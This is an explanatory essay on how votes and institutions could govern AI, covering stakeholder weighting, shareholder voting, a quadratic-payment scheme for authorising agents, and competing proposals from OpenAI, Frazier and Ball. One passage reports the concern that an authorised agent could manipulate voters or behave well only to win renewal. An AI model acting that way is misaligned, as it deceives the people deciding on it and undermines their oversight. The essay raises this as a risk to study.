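Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives the national bodies' votes force, although the standard is voluntary and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published its reference. The process took almost a year and settled how providers should organise their compliance. Legislators had already decided which uses to ban or treat as high-risk.

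### Shares with extra votes

Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, and US companies usually treat their votes on policy proposals as advisory. In February 2024, Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation to which SAG-AFTRA belongs. The proposal asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. It failed, with about 37.5 per cent in favour. The AFL-CIO could submit the proposal only because it held Apple shares, and people whose work Apple's AI might affect could not vote unless they held shares too.

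Apple's ordinary shares carry one vote each, but some other technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. At Meta, certain shares carry ten votes each, and Mark Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them. He owns roughly 13 per cent of the company but controls about 60 per cent of the votes.

If every share votes, the founder's 13 of every 100 shares carry 130 votes and the other 87 carry one each, for a total of 217. Suppose Apple had this structure and its founder-shareholder opposed the AI proposal. Support from 37.5 of every 100 shares would then be 37.5 of the 217 votes, or 17 per cent. A proposal supported by the owners of 60 per cent of the shares would get 28 per cent of the votes if the founder opposed it. Even if every other shareholder supported it, it would get 40 per cent.

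A low reported percentage at such a company therefore doesn't show that most investors were content with its AI policy. A headcount of investors would not measure public opinion either, because it would leave out people who own no shares, and they may have more to lose from a model's mistakes than any shareholder.

### Who counts, and for how much

Each of these groups has a defensible claim to a vote. Union members work under the contract, standards bodies represent countries that will apply the standard, and shareholders have put money at risk. A frontier model affects people in all these ways at once, so a stakeholder vote on it has to combine groups that differ in size and in what they stand to lose, and the weight given to each group can decide the outcome.

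Suppose an authority must decide whether employers may use an AI agent to screen job applicants. The electorate consists of 10 developers, 30 employers and 60 workers. The agent is supported by 80 per cent of the developers, 60 per cent of the employers and 25 per cent of the workers. These levels of support stay the same throughout the next table.

| Weighting | Developers | Employers | Workers | Support | Result |
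|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55% | Authorised |
| Half for workers, a quarter for each other group | 25% | 25% | 50% | 47.5% | Refused |
| One person, one vote | 10% | 30% | 60% | 41% | Refused |

If developers and employers always have the same weight as each other, the result changes when the workers' share of the total weight passes 44 per cent. The ballots can't show whether that share should be above or below 44 per cent. People who think the decision belongs equally to everyone it affects might prefer to count each person's vote equally, while those who worry that workers outnumber the firms that will bear the costs might prefer to give each group equal weight, even though each developer's vote then counts six times as much as each worker's.

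The organisers can change the weights without mentioning them, by redefining the groups. Disputes about how to define groups are therefore often disputes about the result. Suppose the organisers promise every group an equal share but list job applicants and existing employees separately. Workers then have half of the total weight, and if both of their groups give the agent 25 per cent support, it is refused with 47.5 per cent overall. If the organisers instead split developers into companies that train models and companies that adapt them, and both give 80 per cent support, the agent wins with 61 per cent.

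Giving each group one indivisible vote adds a further distortion. Most developers and most employers favour the agent, so it wins by two groups to one, although 59 of the 100 people oppose it. Each national standards body also casts a single vote, however divided its experts are.

### A model that leaves the weights open

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to analyse such choices by modelling a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome. Researchers can then apply conditions like May's or Arrow's to the system and ask how it responds when preferences change.

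Under the framework, stakeholders could have a say in whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to collect, how to label them, which type of model to use and what to train it to do, as well as in the model's final behaviour. The job-screening vote concerns the first of these decisions, and one possible answer is that nobody should use AI for the task.

Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone affected, often including the public at large. They accept that many of these people are not experts, and suggest that they deliberate first or that advocacy groups or regulators represent them. In the example, this definition rules out an electorate of only developers and employers, but it doesn't settle which of the table's three weightings to use. Under the framework, giving the groups equal weight violates anonymity between individuals, because swapping a developer's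 ballot with a worker's could change the total. Whether that is a fault depends on why the groups have equal weight.

Bachmann and colleagues say that different stages may need different weights and that people should set them democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. But choosing the council raises the same difficulty. If each group in the example had one vote on the weights and cared only about the result, developers and employers would choose equal thirds and the agent would win. If each person had one vote, the workers could choose to weight by headcount and the agent would lose. A council drawn by lot might be fairer than either, but its organisers would still have to decide whom to include in the lottery.

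The framework is useful because it makes these choices visible. Bachmann and colleagues do not propose a particular institution, and they did not test the framework on real stakeholders.

### Paying to authorise or halt an agent

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a procedure in which people who benefit from an AI agent spend a special governance currency to authorise it, and people it harms spend the same currency to halt it. The procedure repeats at intervals, so approval expires unless people renew it.

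The payments don't simply add up. The system takes the square root of each person's payment, adds the roots on each side and squares the total:

support = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

If five supporters pay 4 units each, their support is the sum of the square roots of their payments, squared, or (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. A single opponent who pays 36 units produces an opposing total of 36. The agent wins even though its supporters paid a total of 20 units, because here five people count for more than one person who pays more. The square root works much as it does in quadratic voting.

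To start the agent, its supporters must reach a minimum total and beat the opponents by a set margin. A running agent needs a smaller margin to continue, and stops if its lead falls below that. Support then determines how much computing power the agent receives, up to a fixed safety limit that money cannot raise. The authority issues this allowance as a signed digital licence, which the computer chip checks itself. When the licence runs out, the agent stops. If the agent is not authorised, people get their payments back.

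Chandra and colleagues would also require the company that runs the agent to post a bond. If independent adjudicators find that an authorised agent caused harm, the company forfeits the bond to those who had paid to stop the agent and were harmed by it. In return, the company's liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. Anyone harmed who could not afford to object would receive nothing from the bond.

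In the job-screening example, 41 people support the agent and 59 oppose it. If everyone pays 1 unit, the totals are 41² = 1,681 in favour and 59² = 3,481 against, so the agent is refused. If each supporter pays 4 units and each opponent still pays 1, support rises to (41 × 2)² = 6,724 and the agent is approved, provided it also meets the required minimum and margin. Supporters can win a larger total by each paying a little over twice as much as each opponent. The formula reduces the influence of wealth, but wealth can still reverse the result. Chandra and colleagues say that the formula filters out wealth, which is too strong unless everyone starts with similar amounts of the currency, and their model does not require that.

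As with quadratic voting, the same amount of money has more influence when it is split among more people. If the lone opponent in the example gave 4 units each to nine friends, who all paid to halt the agent, the opposing total would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would lose. Checking that each participant is a different real person would not prevent this, because the friends are real. The model relies on outside systems to protect against collusion.

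The procedure also needs a list of eligible people before anyone can pay. Chandra and colleagues recommend it for agents with a clearly defined community, reversible effects and results that outsiders can check, such as an agent that allocates a city's electricity. It suits job screening less well, because future applicants are hard to list in advance and an applicant may never learn that the agent treated them unfairly.

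They say the main unsolved problem is that the agent itself could manipulate the voters. An agent that learns what earns approval could behave well in order to be renewed, or persuade the people who decide on its renewal. Basing compensation on independently checked outcomes helps, but only when someone can establish whether harm occurred.

No one has used either design to govern a frontier model. Chandra and colleagues list general-purpose consumer chatbots among the poor fits for their design, because such chatbots have no bounded community of stakeholders, could contribute to a catastrophe, and can do harm that depends little on how much computing power they use. A single dangerous answer may take only seconds to produce, so reducing the agent's allowance would not prevent it.

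## Arguments for and against deciding AI rules by vote

Whether the public should decide AI rules by vote is partly a moral question, so ballot counts and experiments alone cannot settle it. Arguments on either side can still fail, either because a premise is false or because true premises support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn.

### The argument from participation

The main argument for public votes has four steps:

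1. Frontier AI and the rules about it shape the lives of people who had no part in making either.
2. People who are subject to a rule should share in making it.
3. Companies write many of these rules today, and nobody has given them the authority to do so.
4. The public should therefore vote on the rules.

In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) defend a "Right to AI", modelled on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "Right to the City". They treat AI as infrastructure for a whole society, not merely as a product that experts design. People who dislike a product's rules can buy another one, but they can't opt out of infrastructure such as their city's roads.

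The number of people the second step covers depends on what "subject to" means. On a narrow reading, only those who must obey a rule have a claim to a vote. That includes developers and users but not a job applicant whom an employer screens with a model. On a wide reading, everyone whose interests the rule affects has a claim, including the applicant and perhaps most of the world. Political philosophers disagree about which reading is right.

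On the third step, Frazier (2026) points out in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution of Anthropic's Claude or the equivalent documents at other companies. But a company doesn't normally need public authority to decide what its own product will do, just as a publisher can refuse to print gambling guides without asking the public. The step is more convincing when a company's choice affects people who never agreed to it.

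*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for deciding an issue democratically is stronger if the decision harms or benefits third parties, if those people cannot easily opt out, and if the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. Letting a model search software for security flaws meets all three conditions, because the owner of a hacked computer did not choose the attacker's model. Letting it write explicit stories for one adult mostly does not meet them.

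The fourth step is the weakest. The first three would support any arrangement that gives the public control over the rules, including electing legislators to write them. Supporters of a direct vote need a further reason to justify it.

### Better rules or equal standing

One possible argument for deciding AI rules by vote is that votes produce better rules, because the people affected know things that developers don't. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, observe that this makes the case for participation depend on its results. If a panel of experts wrote better rules, the same argument would favour the panel.

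Wielinga and Buijsman prefer a reason based on how people treat one another. Someone who makes rules for others without listening to them does not treat them as equals and may dominate them, even if the rules are good. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that justice includes people's ability to help determine the conditions in which they act.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may have valued being heard, or may have discovered that no better division existed.

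The experiment only weakly supports a national vote. Each participant could talk to the whole group and might change the result, whereas one voter among millions has almost no influence and may not discuss the question with anyone. People may also think a vote is fair even when it gives them little real influence. In the trials, participants trusted votes that OpenAI was free to ignore.

### How much power a vote transfers

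Companies often use "democratising AI" to mean giving more people access to it. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes this from democratic control over AI governance. The two can conflict, because the public may prefer to restrict access.

Ovadya and colleagues measure democratic control with six Democracy Levels, modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level describes how much power a company, government or other authority has handed to a democratic process. The table is based on their example of rules on persuasion by AI, with a company as the authority.

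| Level | Role of the democratic process | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company |
| 1 | Informs | The company, after asking for recommendations |
| 2 | Specifies | The process writes finished rules, which the company can amend or veto only by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The process, unless an agreed procedure finds its rules infeasible |
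| 4 | Starts automatically | As at level 3, but a set event, such as a planned model release, triggers the process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes, and check one another |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's trial with public principles at level 1. Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a released model, but it had not promised to do so. To reach level 2, it would have had to decide in advance how to merge, reword, accept or reject the public's statements. To reach level 3, it would also have had to commit to adopting them.

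One organisation can be at several levels. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts (level 4) but only gives opinions on Meta's general policies (level 1). Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't necessarily mean the public decides.

Facebook's 2009 voting system looked like level 4 because enough comments triggered a vote, but it never rose above level 1 because turnout was always too low to bind the company. Level 3 has a similar loophole, since whoever judges feasibility may regain a veto, much as moderators in Anthropic's trial could remove proposals they thought impossible.

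Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level can bind an authority to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to keep its promise, and the public's willingness to accept the result.

### What voters know and how fast they can act

An essay published by the German journalism centre Publix lists common doubts about democratic control of AI. Misinformation can mislead voters, and polarised societies may ignore expert advice.

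Voters' accuracy matters most for questions with a correct answer, such as whether identity checks would stop attackers from using a security tool. Condorcet showed that a majority is more reliable than one voter if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. If 101 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 voters, this rises to 99.9 per cent. But if each voter has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time and the majority of 1,001 almost never. Adding voters can therefore make the decision worse. Voters' mistakes may also not be independent, since a misleading campaign can cause most of them to make the same one.

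Other questions have no technical answer. Engineers may be able to estimate how many attacks a tool would enable and how many it would prevent, but they have no special authority to decide how many attacks are worth accepting for better defences. A sensible division would let experts estimate the consequences and voters choose between them. This division is never perfect, because whoever writes the voters' briefing decides which consequences to mention.

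Legislators also lack technical knowledge and depend on advice, so voters' lack of it is a better reason to inform them before they decide than to leave the decision to a company.

A harder problem is that votes are slow and AI changes quickly. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. Many legal thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. A California initiative filed in October 2025 would not have reached voters for more than a year.

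Frazier's answer is to regulate outcomes instead of model features. A ban on using AI to break into someone else's computer does not go out of date when developers change their training methods. A licence for security work is harder to write this way, because someone has to define which users and tools it covers. Voters could approve the licence and let an agency update the details, but they would control less of the final rule.

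Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow, and that companies can act faster than governments. OpenAI's grant teams built and tested their prototypes in about three months, but none of their votes was binding. Some critics fear that votes would hold democratic countries back against their rivals. Ovadya and colleagues answer that such votes put democratic values into practice, which is a reason to accept some delay but does not show that the delay would be harmless.

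### Rights and borders

Majorities can also use a vote to impose their way of life on minorities. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* criticises the idea that democracy means finding the majority's supposedly true values and making minorities follow them. If 70 of 100 voters wanted to stop models from helping to write sermons for the religion of the other 30, the ban would pass even under a two-thirds rule.

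A list of rights enforced by courts would better protect the 30. Ovadya and colleagues say that democracy often includes human rights and the rule of law, and they would ideally leave most choices about AI to individual users. But judges would then decide which questions voters may answer. Barring only votes that restrict AI would not protect everyone, because a majority can also harm a minority by permitting a use, such as surveillance of its places of worship.

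Companies restrict minorities too. Anthropic, for example, bans sexually explicit content for every user, without a user vote. Users who object can switch to another company more easily than they can escape a national law. But Ovadya and colleagues point out that switching is often difficult, particularly when a company has built its AI into a device or service.

A vote can also affect people outside the electorate. Suppose a country with 200 million voters approves open access to a security tool by 60 per cent to 40. Another 800 million people abroad face the same attacks, and only 40 per cent of them support open access. The measure passes with 120 million votes, although only 440 million of the billion people affected, or 44 per cent, support it.

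Separate national votes can solve this for uses whose effects stay within a country, such as screening applicants for local jobs, but not for a tool that lets someone in one country attack computers in another. However, a company or a national legislature that permits such a tool also decides for foreigners, so the objection is no reason to prefer either to a referendum. A worldwide vote would include the people affected, but its organisers would have to choose, as standards bodies do, between counting countries and counting people.

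### Whether existing institutions are enough

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, accepts that democracies should govern AI but opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about it. He makes five objections:

- AI governance does not need the kind of legitimacy that wider participation is meant to provide;
- participation duplicates existing institutions;
- it uses up resources, which leads to injustices;
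- it creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own;
- it is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The charge of duplication is strong when a legislature has already acted. The European Parliament and the Council had authority to write Article 5, and a separate referendum would have needed a way to resolve conflicts with their decision. The charge is weaker for questions that legislators have left to companies, such as whether a chatbot may help with political campaigning. Himmelreich's supporters could say that a legislature can step in whenever it wants. Frazier doubts that it will, and complains that by June 2026 Congress had still not strengthened the federal cybersecurity agency in response to the "Mythos Moment", named after an Anthropic model.

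Ovadya and colleagues also think government action is essential but insufficient. They argue that companies have better access to the relevant information, that some governments are themselves undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. These are good reasons to involve companies but weaker reasons to let them run the votes, because democratic tools can give a company legitimacy without real accountability, as Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* warns.

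Whether a vote would be too burdensome depends on its type. Asking every citizen to study dozens of use categories would favour people with spare time, whereas a paid panel chosen by lot would spread the burden more fairly. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* argues that people use claims about cost, slowness and complexity to sideline participation, and that large changes to workplaces and public services need a legitimate mandate. The need for a mandate justifies some expense, but an elected government could also provide one.

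In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Even if all eight arguments fail, supporters of a referendum still have to show that it would work better than the alternatives. Riker's argument from instability is not a reason to prefer a legislature to a referendum, because majorities can cycle in a legislature too.

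### Four ways to decide on security searches

Applying every design to the same question and the same opinions shows their practical differences most clearly. Suppose again that 40% of the public favors a ban on security searches, 35% favors open access and 25% favors vetted access, with the same second choices as before. Open access is the current rule.

A binding referendum would apply to every developer in the territory, whether or not they agreed. The outcome would depend on which proposal reached the ballot. A proposed ban would fail by 60 to 40, leaving open access in place, while a proposal for vetted access would pass by 65 to 35 and end open access.

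**Frazier's council** would consist of 100 Americans chosen by lot, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing. It would select three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures could propose constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would assess the risks of each proposal but have no say in the selection. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's training material, so companies would help to teach the people who judge their proposals.

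Suppose the council splits exactly as the public does and each camp has three constitutions to support. If every member votes for three and the top three win, the 40 supporters of a ban fill all three places. If a proportional method gives each camp one place, companies can choose the constitution that allows open access. A ban would apply to federal contractors only if all three winning constitutions contained it. A proportional method could therefore let a minority on the council keep open access available.

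Chance also matters in a group this small. A view held by 55 per cent of the public will fail to win a majority among 100 randomly chosen people about 18 per cent of the time, even before the briefing changes anyone's mind. Companies could also refuse the federal contracts or offer different models to other customers, although Frazier expects many private buyers to prefer the federal standard.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) aims for **rule by elected government**. Congress would pass a national law modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois, and override state laws on the same frontier risks. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend safeguards. For example, if CAISI recommended limiting security searches to vetted users, the developer could still offer open access, provided it published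 the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this system would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. She suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of granting automatic permission. She also warns that Congress could override state laws before anyone had developed the tests meant to replace them. Liability and disclosure would remain, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Another of her concerns is that companies would help design the tests.

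OpenAI says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but its blueprint lets developers decide whether to release a model. These positions are compatible if Congress knowingly chooses that arrangement. Khan also accepts that it is legitimate to value not giving one government censor power over every release. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic instead proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail tests.

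Ball's alternative is **competing private regulators**. Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose to be certified by one. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) over its customers' misuse of a model. One body might require identity checks for security searches, while another might rely on monitoring. Ball wants these approaches to compete because nobody yet knows which works best.

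Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer commits fraud by phone. But if a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would lose a possible claim against the developer. Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifying body. Ball includes safeguards against this, but certification would mean little if they failed.

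| Design | Who sets the agenda | Who can be outvoted or overruled | How people can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding referendum | Whoever can get a proposal onto the ballot | Developers and any minority of voters | Another vote, or the legislature if the law allows |
| Frazier's council | Companies, researchers and petitioners submit constitutions | Members in the minority; other citizens have no vote | CAISI can reconvene the council; the next council can amend or replace its choices |
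| OpenAI's blueprint | Congress, with CAISI designing the tests | Legislators in the minority, state governments and CAISI itself | New legislation, audits, disclosure and liability after harm |
| Private regulators | Government authorises the bodies, which set their own standards | Nobody votes on the standards; victims of misuse lose some claims | Government oversight, or a move to a better body |

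The referendum is the only one of the four designs that would impose its rule on a developer that rejected it. The council offers companies a choice of constitutions, the blueprint lets them overrule the evaluator, and private certification is voluntary. The referendum therefore gives the public the most control, but it is also where a badly drafted proposal could do the most damage before anyone corrected it.

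### Disagreements about facts and about values

One way to separate the two is to ask whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same evidence. In most of the disputes, research could settle only part of the disagreement.

| Dispute | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can briefed citizens judge the effects of a licence as well as specialists? | How many attacks are worth accepting for better defences? |
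| Speed | How long does each design take to respond to a new capability? | Is it worse to permit a harmful use or ban a helpful one in the meantime? |
| Rights | How often do majorities vote to restrict minorities? | Which choices should no majority control? |
| Jurisdiction | How far does one country's rule change models elsewhere? | Do foreigners whom the rule affects deserve a vote? |
| Existing institutions | Do legislatures and agencies act on known problems? | Does a legislature's silence entitle companies to decide? |
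| Private regulators | Do competing bodies lower their standards to attract developers? | Should victims give up some claims in return for certification? |

The case for a vote depends both on whether participation matters for its own sake and on how well the voters' rules would work. Suppose an expert agency's rules would prevent 90 of 100 serious attacks and the voters' rules would prevent 85. Someone who cares only about results would choose the agency. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that a just procedure can sometimes outweigh the best outcome, so they could consistently choose the vote. If the voters' rules prevented only 20 attacks, many people who value participation would probably choose the agency too.
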